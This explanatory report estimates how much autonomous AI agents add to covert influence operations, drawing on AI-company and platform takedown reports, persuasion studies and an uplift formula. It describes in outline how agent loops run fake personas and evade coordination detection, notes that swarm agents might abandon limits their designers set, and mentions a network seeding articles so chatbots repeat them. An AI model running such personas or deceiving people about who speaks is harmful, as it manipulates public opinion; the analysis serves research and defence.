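# How much autonomous AI agents add to influence operations beyond conventional bot networks

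## Bot networks, troll farms and AI agents: how each works

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The sponsor may be a government, a political party or a company that sells the service to clients, and it usually uses fake accounts, news sites or institutes that pose as independent voices. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of someone who creates a hundred social media accounts that look like ordinary citizens of a country, then uses them all to push the same political view for a week. The content may be true, because the deception is about who is speaking, and platforms police it on that basis. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes such networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning the coordinated use of false identities, whatever the accounts post.

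Influence networks have targeted at least 135 countries since Meta began reporting the networks it removes, according to the company's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The networks came from 81 countries, led by Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). For most of that time, operators used scripts to run accounts automatically and staff to run them by hand. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the work of both, and researchers disagree about how much that changes.

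### The stages of an operation

Most operations pass through planning, account building, content production, distribution and reporting. Anthropic's report covers nine operations that used its model Claude. It is especially informative about the early stages because an AI company may see operators drafting their plans, whereas a social media platform usually sees an operation only after its posts are circulating.

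Planning means choosing an audience, a message and the voices that will carry it. Anthropic linked an operation against voters in Malaysia to an Istanbul technology company. The operators loaded census and electoral data into a system that profiled all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Iranian state institutions used Claude to draft doctrine manuals, personas (invented identities for fake accounts) and databases of people to target.

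The operators then need accounts and outlets. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, set up about 70 fake local news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. It created most of these within a few weeks in mid-2025. New accounts look suspicious, so operators often let them behave ordinarily for a while before using them in an operation.

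Producing content used to take most of the labour. LKM's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, many of them real news stories with a political slant added. One man's operation in Bangladesh was cruder. His program requested fixed batches from Claude, each with 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image-generator prompts.

An influence operation can distribute its material through posts, comments, advertisements or media that the sponsor already controls. In September 2025, LKM's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which exposed their coordination. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator sent his material to a local FM station.

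Finally, the operators have to show a client or a superior that the money had an effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers internal reporting in both of its cases, one Russian and one Iranian. Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to prepare reports for their superiors. Such reports deserve suspicion. The Malaysian platform's dashboard tracked likes and views, and for one senior official's account it recorded figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify. The dashboard also had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, so the figures available to a client may have come mainly from the operator's own bots.

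### Conventional bot networks

*Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) defines a bot as a social media account controlled mostly by software. In a conventional bot network, the software follows fixed rules and contains no language model. According to *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (2020), the bots of the late 2000s did simple tasks, such as reposting everything from a set list of accounts or finding news on the web and posting it. One of the first political uses, according to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), was in the 2010 special election in Massachusetts, where a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against a candidate on Twitter.

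The operator first registers or buys accounts and gives each a name and a picture. A script then logs in to the accounts and posts prepared messages at set times. Often the message is a template that the script fills in with a candidate's name, a hashtag or a link. The script also responds to simple triggers. For example, when one account in the network posts, the others like and repost the message. To collect followers, some bots search for popular accounts, follow them and ask them to follow back. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) describes this tactic and the market for fake followers, where a few dollars could buy thousands. The same sellers offered likes, comments and made-to-order personas. Basic bots required no programming, because technology blogs published ready-made tools.

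This mutual amplification is meant to influence both people and the platform's ranking software. People may mistake a high number of likes for real popularity, and the software may show the post to more users because it seems to be drawing interest.

Bot networks are bad at conversation, and their repetition makes them easier to detect. A script cannot answer a question its programmer did not foresee, so the network can make a slogan look popular but cannot defend it when somebody objects. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) recounts that simple detection methods caught early spambots, which had little or no personal information in their profiles. Operators moved on to fuller profiles and to accounts that worked in groups. A single account in such a group may look normal, but an investigator who compares enough of the accounts can see that they share the same text and posting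 rhythm.

Some operators still prefer volume. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, buys advertisements that consist of a few words over an image. It builds no audience and keeps replacing the websites and accounts it loses. Meta says its automated systems typically block the advertisements before anyone sees them.

### Troll farms

A troll farm is a staffed office whose employees run fake accounts by hand. Unlike a scripted bot, an employee can follow a thread, understand a joke, answer an insult and drop a line of argument that is going badly. Some of these workforces have been large. According to PolitiFact, Iran had recruited thousands of people with training in blogging, content production and multimedia design by 2011.

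People also need wages, supervision and sleep, and they need to write convincingly in the language of the target country. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the example of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm that targeted American voters in 2016. One percent of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and his co-authors see the case as showing that human operations are costly and slow, which AI could help overcome, though they add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. The exposure figure fits at least as well with the explanation that the agency had few followers outside a small circle. In that case, faster and cheaper writing would mostly produce more posts for the same circle.

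In practice, influence operations mix the methods of bot networks and troll farms. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) distinguishes fully automated accounts, human-run accounts, and "cyborgs" that combine the two. *Social Bots* (2017), which predates today's language models, discusses hybrids in which people steer automated accounts. It also reports a Twitter trial in which 30 bots tried to gain followers and spread harmless content. In such hybrids, a person writes the content and a script distributes it, so the fair comparison for an AI agent is an office that already uses scripts, rather than a script alone.

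### The agent loop

An autonomous agent is a language model in a loop that observes, chooses actions and carries them out with little human direction. The model alone takes in text and returns text. It cannot press a button on a website, and by default it retains nothing from one request to the next. Ordinary software around the model supplies the missing parts. For a fake account, one turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

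1. The software loads the persona from memory. This is usually a text file with a name, an age, a home town, opinions and a way of writing, plus a record of what the account has said so far and the goal of the campaign.
2. It collects what the account can see: new posts in the feed, replies, view counts, the day's news.
3. It sends all of this to the model, which picks the next action from a list, such as posting, replying, liking, following someone or waiting.
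4. If the action needs words, the model writes them in the persona's voice and the software posts them.
5. The software records what happened next (an answer, silence, the removal of the post) and adds it to memory, so that the following turn starts from a different file.

Suppose a fake account poses as a retired bus driver who opposes a fuel tax, and a stranger replies that the tax pays for the local hospital. A scripted bot posts its next scheduled line regardless. A troll farm employee answers if one is on shift and has time. An AI agent can concede the point about the hospital, turn to the cost of driving to work, and save a note that this stranger cares about the hospital.

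Anthropic found some of this in use in an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The operators shared an agent platform where each workspace kept long-term memory files, including lists of approved sources and banned words, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. One operator had the agent go through roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that AI was involved. People still ran the operation, with a committee approving content and managers reviewing it.

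The same loop can run a whole campaign. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes a design with five specialised agents under a central coordinating program. One agent looks for receptive communities, one invents personas, one writes, one manages the accounts and one measures the results. They share a memory of targets, personas and tactics. The stages are close to those of a human operation, but the measurements go back to the earlier agents and change what they do next. In the older operations that the report uses for comparison, a person looked at the results and adjusted the campaign by hand.

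A loop of this kind can adjust only to what it measures, and likes and replies are poor evidence that someone has changed their mind. Language also limits these agents. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, and that a grammatical sentence may still be wrong for the place and its politics. Such mistakes can expose a persona. But the shortage of data behind them also weakens the automated systems that look for fake accounts in those languages, so it is hard to say whether operators or defenders gain.

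### A ladder of autonomy

The Africa paper, published in October 2026, also sets out four levels for sorting these systems. Conventional bot networks fall below all four.

The first level is AI-assisted content production, in which people use a model to write, translate, summarise or vary messages and do the rest themselves. The second is coordinated synthetic personas, in which many accounts keep distinct identities and spread aligned content, but people still direct most of what they do. In the third, adaptive multi-agent campaigning, agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. In the fourth, the goal-revising swarm, agents also change their intermediate objectives and redistribute the work among themselves. Agents ordered to weaken support for a treaty might stop arguing about its cost, choose to discredit the chief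 negotiator instead, and move half the accounts to that task.

In the Africa paper, Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as a coordinated set of AI agents that keep partly lasting identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to feedback and jointly pursue an influence goal with some autonomy. They treat these properties as matters of degree. By this definition, a flood of AI-written posts is not in itself a swarm, nor is a set of accounts that repost central messages on a schedule or a team of people who use AI to manage many profiles. In the 2025 paper, Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms would be a new kind of threat and define them more strictly, also requiring minimal human oversight and the ability to work across platforms.

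The lower two levels are now routine. In its August 2026 report, Meta identified generative AI use in every network it disclosed removing, ranging from simple profile photos to fully automated content production. One Russian network gave its invented people matching photos, videos, biographies and research articles. Two years earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), a Russian "AI-enhanced" bot farm had used 968 accounts to spread disinformation in the United States and abroad.

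An operation can be highly automated without using an adaptive agent. The Bangladeshi program ran with very little oversight once its owner had set it up, and a second script queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. But the program produced the same fixed batches whatever the audience did, so it was closer to a scripted bot with better writing than to an adaptive agent.

Evidence for the third level came in September 2026, when Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their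 messaging. American officials described this as one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The campaigns were also crude. In one Israeli case, described in the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT*, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had agents use them to comment on posts to raise engagement. Its co-founder said that they were not very successful, and that the project was defensive research, not an influence campaign.

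These agents clearly had the independence that the third level requires. That level also requires adapting to how the audience responds, which a campaign may not do even if every stage is automated. Meta, however, describes systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with minimal human intervention, so the third level seems to be in use at least in part, and in rough form.

Nobody has documented a fully autonomous swarm running an influence operation. In October 2026 Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of such swarms operating at scale, and they expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. In all nine of Anthropic's cases, people set the objectives.

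### The Breakout Scale

To judge whether anyone outside the operation saw the content, which these levels don't indicate, investigators mostly use a six-category scale that Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, proposed in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020. The lower three categories depend on whether content stays on one platform and whether it stays in one community, while the upper three depend on who picks it up.

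| Category | How far the content has travelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 posts in praise of Kenya's energy minister, which stayed among fake accounts and local influencers |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | LKM Company's 70 news sites and their matching X accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Bangladeshi fake news videos, on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
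| Four | Mainstream media, beyond social media | The Russian operator's scripts in the Central African Republic, on FM radio and in local news outlets |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people repeat it | Leaked British-American trade documents that Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn presented to the press in 2019 |
| Six | A policy response, another concrete action, or a call for violence | Opposing street protests in Houston that the Internet Research Agency organised through Facebook in 2016 |

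The first four ratings are Anthropic's. The trade documents had circulated online through accounts tied to Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that relied on forgeries and fake accounts. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) reports that the operation produced at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms between 2014 and 2020. Very little of that content attracted attention, and the operation reached Category Five only because one politician picked up the trade documents.

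An operation can also reach a high category through an outlet its sponsor owns, without deceiving an independent newsroom. Anthropic's Category Four rating rests on the radio station in the Central African Republic. Investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017.

The Breakout Scale rates how far an operation spreads, not how much it changes opinions. Nimmo designed it that way deliberately. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. Investigators can see where a post has spread on the day they find it, but they can rarely find out what its readers believed beforehand or what else they saw that week. An operation may therefore reach Category Five without persuading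 anyone, or persuade someone in a private conversation without changing its rating.

That gap matters more for agents than for bots. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but is poorly suited to those meant to build relationships or settle into a community. Anthropic put the operation that impersonated the Iranian activist in Category Two because of its broadcasts and social media accounts. The conversations with the activist's contacts, some of them inside Iran, did not affect the rating.

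## What uplift means and how it could be calculated

Uplift is the difference between what an operation achieves with AI and what the same actor would have achieved without it (the baseline). Investigators can observe only the operation that took place, so they have to estimate the baseline from similar actors, earlier campaigns or experiments.

Researchers use the word "uplift" loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute applies it to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next. The paper notes that "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a "treatment effect" can be zero or negative. A model can make an operation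 less effective, for example if readers recognise chatbot prose and stop trusting the account.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift for harmful uses as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies similar reasoning to models that anyone can download, and names influence operations as one possible misuse. An analyst first establishes how much of the harm already happens without the models and how well existing defences work against it, then assesses what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quantifies this for cybercrime by estimating each risk factor as if attackers got no significant benefit from AI, then calculating how much risk AI adds.

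### The choice of baseline

The apparent size of the uplift depends on what the agents replace. Against a conventional bot network, every real exchange with a stranger counts as a gain. Against a troll farm, whose employees already hold conversations, the gains are in hours, languages and wages. If the operators already use a chatbot to write and translate, agents mainly save them the work of directing the accounts. Only this last comparison isolates what autonomy adds, because its baseline already includes AI.

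Suppose, with invented figures, that a network of agents changes 300 people's minds about a policy. For the same budget, scripted bots would have changed 10, a troll farm 200, and a team with a chatbot 270. The uplift is then 290, 100 or 30 people, depending on which alternative the agents are compared with.

The comparison also has to be between what the same actor does with AI and what it would have done without it. Anthropic says that the manuals, persona systems and target databases that Iranian institutions produced with Claude would otherwise have required a fully staffed program office. If the institutions would have paid for such an office, AI saved them the wages, but if they would have gone without, everything they produced with Claude counts as uplift. A state body might well have found the money. The man in Bangladesh who generated fake news with his own program probably could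 not have hired a newsroom, so his baseline may be the few posts a day he could write himself.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend experiments with at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI. For influence operations, these correspond roughly to a troll farm, an autonomous agent and an AI-assisted operation. Comparing the last two shows whether the team improves on the agent's output or only passes it on.

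Running that experiment on the public would mean running an influence operation. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) write in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* that sending troll-style messages to real users would perhaps be the most valid way to measure their effect, but highly unethical. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest harmless proxy tasks instead, although people's performance on a proxy may not predict what they could do in a real campaign. In practice, researchers have to build an estimate from quantities they can measure separately.

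### An operation's effect as a product

One simple way to write an operation's direct effect on opinion is as a product of four quantities:

E = N × s × r × p

- N is the number of messages that the accounts would send if the platform removed none of them.
- s is the share of accounts that survive. To keep things simple, a removed account counts as having delivered nothing.
- r is the number of real people that each delivered message reaches, leaving out bots and the operation's own accounts.
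- p is the average change in opinion per person reached, expressed here as the probability that the person changes their mind.

E is then the expected number of people who change their minds, and uplift is E with AI minus E for the baseline.

Political scientists have long separated reach from persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from John Zaller's point that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. According to the paper, most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because participants in experiments have to read what researchers show them.

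Reach can matter far more than persuasiveness. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who tested how 130 headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, then combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did the most harm per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. In total, unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as the flagged posts did.

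That calculation doesn't need to account for whether accounts survive, because the links had already received their views. An estimate for a covert operation must include survival, since the operation can lose its accounts at any time.

The three possible gains from AI affect different terms in the formula. The scale effect raises N. The quality effect raises p, and may also raise r if people share a well-made post, or s if an account is harder to tell from a real one. Adaptivity can raise p when an agent answers somebody's objection, r when it learns which posts spread, and s when it adjusts to removals.

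Because the quantities multiply, a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. They also affect each other. A sudden flood of posts may attract the platform's attention and lower s, and people who see the same account every hour may mute it, which lowers r. The formula leaves out some kinds of harm, such as intimidating an activist or persuading the public that nobody online is real.

### A worked example

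All the numbers in this example are invented. An operation without AI prepares 10,000 messages. Half of its accounts survive, so it delivers 5,000 messages. Each delivered message reaches 20 people who have not seen the campaign before, which makes 100,000 people in total. One in a thousand of them changes their mind, or 100 people. The operators then adopt AI and produce ten times as many messages of the same quality.

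| Case | Messages (N) | Share surviving (s) | New people per message (r) | Chance of changing a mind (p) | Minds changed (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Ten times the output, fixed reach per message | 100,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Ten times the output, fixed total audience of 120,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.001 | 120 |
| Ten times the output, fixed reach per message, more removals | 100,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.001 | 400 |

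If reach per message stays the same, ten times as many messages change ten times as many minds, and the uplift is 900 people. But suppose only 120,000 people come across these accounts. The operation without AI already reached 100,000 of them, so the extra 90,000 messages can reach at most 20,000 new people, and the uplift falls to at most 20.

The extra messages still have some effect, because the same people now see the campaign about eight times each. If that repetition made each person 50% more likely to change their mind, the total would be 180. It would return to 1,000 only if the eighth message worked as well as the first.

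When the audience is fixed, improving the messages changes more minds than sending more of them. Doubling p at the original output changes 200 minds, while sending ten times as many messages changes 120.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the messages spread. Accounts that mostly follow and repost one another have a nearly fixed audience, while accounts that reply under strangers' posts can reach new readers each time. The repliers' reach per message may therefore decline less, at least until people or platforms filter them out.

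### Large multiples of small effects

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to report uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. This ratio has no units, so researchers can compare very different tasks. If the people without AI score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has given someone an entirely new capability.

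Measuring uplift as a ratio makes sense for a task such as synthesising a virus, where a single success may be catastrophic. For influence operations, the absolute number of people persuaded, compared with something like the margin in an election, is a better guide to harm. An operation that goes from changing one mind to changing ten has a ratio of ten, as does one that goes from 10,000 to 100,000, but only the second could plausibly swing a close national election. An operator whose posts used to persuade nobody and now persuade one person has an infinite ratio.

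A ratio of results also leaves out cost, so it misses the benefit when an operation uses AI to achieve the same results for less money. Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. In their experiments the two methods were about equally persuasive, so the difference came from the cost of reaching people and an assumption about how well laboratory results carry over to real life.

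The result depends on that assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in the experiment would remain outside it. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation used the lowest, 1%, and applied no discount to the chatbot. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per voter, less than the chatbot.

Even if the chatbot is cheaper per voter, a campaign may be unable to reach many voters with it. The $48 figure comes from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain around 5,500 votes. An advertisement on Meta, Facebook's parent company, offered people a dollar to talk to the chatbot. It was seen by 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person made at least two statements. Chen and colleagues concluded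 that conventional methods were still much easier to scale.

Lower costs could increase the total harm from influence operations by making more of them worth running, even if no single operation becomes more effective. Anthropic argues that in hacking, autonomy cuts an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so marginal targets become worth attacking. Similarly, a sponsor that would never pay 20 writers to sway a mayoral election might pay for a few agents.

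### The Internet Research Agency as a measured baseline

Any multiple has to start from a number. For troll farms, the best evidence concerns the Internet Research Agency and the 2016 election.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,496 American Twitter users during the influence campaign. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in April 2016, again just before the election, and once more afterwards to ask how they had voted. The researchers also collected the 1.2 billion posts from every account these users followed and looked for those from accounts that Twitter later linked to foreign governments.

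About 63% of the sample had at least one of the agency's posts in their feed, which suggests that some 32 million Americans could have seen one. In the last month of the campaign, however, the average user had about four such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user had none, because 10% of users accounted for nearly all the exposure. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so most of the agency's effort on behalf of Donald Trump went to people who already favoured him.

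The study also bears on the choice between fixed reach and a fixed audience. 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content that appeared in people's feeds. By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposure came from ordinary users' reposts. Most of the accounts therefore contributed almost nothing, and ten times as many of them would have added little. But if a few accounts succeed largely by luck, ten times as many accounts could produce ten times as many successes. The data cannot show how much of the accounts' success was due to luck.

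Eady and colleagues looked for effects by comparing each person's answers before and after the campaign. Exposure was associated with a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78), which is indistinguishable from zero. They also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect above a chosen size, on 18 measures of respondents' positions and of how far apart respondents thought the candidates were. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such tests because failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Eady and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one measure.

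That limit is fairly loose. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the limit. Their study makes a large effect unlikely but could easily have missed one as small as that of ordinary political advertising. Likewise, the upper end of the voting estimate, 0.78 points, is about equal to Trump's margin in Wisconsin. However, the estimate covers only Twitter users, who were roughly a fifth of American adults at the time.

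The study's design has other limits. People were not randomly assigned to see Russian posts, so those who saw them may differ from the rest in ways the surveys missed. The researchers knew which posts were available in each feed but not which ones people read, and they had no data from Facebook or Instagram.

Bail and colleagues studied a stronger form of exposure, contact with the agency's accounts, which included liking or reposting a troll's message and following a troll, but also seeing a friend mention one. They used surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017, along with a list of 4,256 agency accounts from Twitter. Contact had no significant effect on any of six measures, which covered feelings towards the other party, political ideology, and which political accounts people followed. About 19% of the sample had interacted with the accounts at some point,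 but these interactions made up on average only 0.1% of those people's likes, mentions and reposts.

This null result is weaker than it sounds. The main comparison involved only 44 people who first came into contact with a troll between the two surveys, and 1,106 who did not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could detect only a large change. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people in the contact group. It also detected no effect, but it measured only where people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The main surveys took place a year after the election, after Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, and they left out independents, who may be easier to persuade.

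One study suggests the opposite. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) found that the agency's posting fell by 35% on Russian public holidays, which have no obvious connection to American politics. On those days, betting markets put the Democrats' chance of winning the 2016 election about one percentage point higher. But the result rests on only 15 holidays, and since the odds peaked on the holiday itself, the trolls may have affected the mood of people who bet on politics without changing how anyone voted. The study found no similar effect on odds for the 2020 election, though its data for that race covered only eight holidays, all very early in the campaign.

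None of these measures would capture the effect of people believing that an operation worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which weakened their trust in the election. An operation can cause this kind of harm when the press exposes it, even if it posts hardly anything persuasive.

Based on the surveys, a small direct effect is still the most reasonable baseline for a troll farm. Neither survey could distinguish the effect of the agency's work from zero, and agents that only matched its employees at ten times the volume would be multiplying that effect.

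### What Anthropic measures

AI companies can see part of what operators do with AI, which is the other side of the comparison. In the cyber operations section of its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. For influence operations, Anthropic instead rates reach, using the Breakout Scale.

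Speed and scale would mostly affect N in an influence operation. Nothing in the list corresponds directly to r, the number of real people reached. This matters less in hacking, because a break-in does damage as soon as it succeeds, whereas a post has no direct effect on opinion until someone reads it.

A reach rating supplies some of that missing information, but it has no baseline for what the operation would have reached without AI. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic owed his high rating to a Wagner-funded radio station that existed before Claude, so its listeners would have heard pro-Russian programmes anyway. To calculate the uplift, an investigator would need to know how those programmes would have differed without Claude and whether the difference changed what listeners believed.

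## Three views of what agents add

Researchers agree that language models make propaganda easy to write, but disagree about whether writing it was ever the hard part. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do things that neither bot networks nor troll farms could. A swarm is a group of agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and adapt. Sceptics, mainly the media researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reply that propagandists already had enough material and were short of people willing to look at it. On a third view, agents mainly save labour. A few people can now do the work of a staffed office, so more groups can run an operation, even if each operation works no better than before.

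In the formula E = N × s × r × p, the labour argument is about the cost of producing N messages. The sceptics point to r, the number of real people each message reaches, and to how hard it is to raise p, the chance of changing a mind. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to improve all four terms.

### Swarms as a change in kind

The argument that swarms of AI agents differ from older botnets appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and in *Science* in January 2026. In the preprint, Schroeder and colleagues compared older botnets to megaphones that repeat one script, and swarms to "adaptive conversationalists" with thousands of personas. They attributed the difference to five advances.

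One capability agents could add is coordination without constant central control. A single operator could run thousands of personas that react to their own surroundings and synchronise with a central program only occasionally, leaving investigators fewer commands to trace. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such agents might even develop their own norms and division of labour, and that these norms might change suddenly, leading the agents to abandon limits their designers set. This would make the swarm unpredictable for its operator too, giving the operator a reason to keep tighter control.

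The agents could also map who follows whom, find communities whose beliefs suit the campaign, and join them by writing the way their members do. This infiltration is the main way a swarm would raise r, because an account that wins followers inside a real community reaches people whom an isolated bot network cannot.

Accounts run by AI agents would be more likely to survive if each had its own profile photo, slang and habits, because they would lack the shared text and posting rhythm that expose a bot network.

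Constant testing is the fourth advance. An A/B test shows two versions of a message to comparable audiences and keeps the one that does better. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could run millions of small tests and spread the winners faster than any human team. They qualified this in the preprint, writing that people would still steer the agents in the near term and that no system can improve without a measurable response. The need for a measurable response is a serious limit because tests can require many readers. A conventional test needs about 160,000 readers for each version to tell reliably whether 1.1% of them click on a message rather than 1%. A swarm with a small audience could detect only large differences.

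Finally, because agents don't tire, they could stay in a community for a long time and gradually shift its language, symbols and sense of who belongs.

Together, these abilities would let an operator fabricate a consensus. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a news item from the University of British Columbia, where one of the authors works, describes this as a danger beyond false content. People judge what is sensible partly by what others seem to think. If 50 strangers in a neighbourhood group, with different jobs and politics, all come to the same view of a new tax, a reader may reasonably count that as 50 judgements, but it is only one if a single operator runs all the accounts. This also undermines the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's combined guesses to beat an expert's. That tendency depends on independent errors partly cancelling out, and accounts run by one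 operator share the same error. Agents could also plant a claim in communities that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support across party lines.

No single post has to be persuasive for this to work. Conventional bot networks already try to create the same impression with likes and reposts. Schroeder and colleagues concede this, but expect swarms to do it with far more sophistication. Their claim that swarms are different in kind therefore depends on whether people who would ignore many identical posts would believe varied posts from many distinct personas.

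Several of the other harms they list don't require persuasion. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician, adapting to each reply, until the target withdraws from public life. People who learn that much of what they read is artificial might retreat into private groups. Platforms might then rank posts by follower counts and verification badges, which favours celebrities over ordinary users. Operators can also write for machines, which doesn't depend on getting human attention. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them and future chatbots will repeat them.

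The *Science* article is more cautious than the preprint. It says the harms are conditional and depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate content. The preprint attributed the Internet Research Agency's limited reach to human labour, blunt messaging and slow iteration, and said that language models remove those limits. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues say they do not claim that the agency failed entirely because of technical shortcomings.

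The choice of baseline also makes the agents' contribution look larger. In The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* (2026), a member of the team calls them far more scalable, sophisticated and adaptive than "simple scripted misinformation campaigns". That is surely right, but compared with a troll farm, a swarm is new only in that thousands of accounts could hold conversations at once and share what they learn.

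Some people who expect a large effect don't think it depends on tailoring. Lukasz Olejnik, who co-wrote the Africa paper that set out the four levels of autonomy, argues in *Weaponising AI* (2026) that political actors can shape attitudes by generating large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without psychological profiling. If so, an operator would gain little from mapping communities, and a system much simpler than a swarm would be enough.

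### The defences they propose

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarm operations more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but they do not expect any defence to stop them altogether. They would start by having platforms monitor traffic continuously for improbable coordination, with public audits. Platforms would be judging behaviour, so they would not have to rule on what is true. But real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts, and operators can train agents to imitate them. To keep up, defenders could release simulated swarms into artificial copies of a platform's network and see which ones the detectors miss.

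Platforms may not want to search hard for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour legal requirements, enforced by barring platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that a government could use such rules to punish platforms selectively.

Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts very likely to come from a swarm, though a swarm could corrupt the system by falsely reporting its opponents. When a platform confirms manipulation, openly labelled defensive agents could post corrections. Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous of their measures, because a government could use the same agents against its critics.

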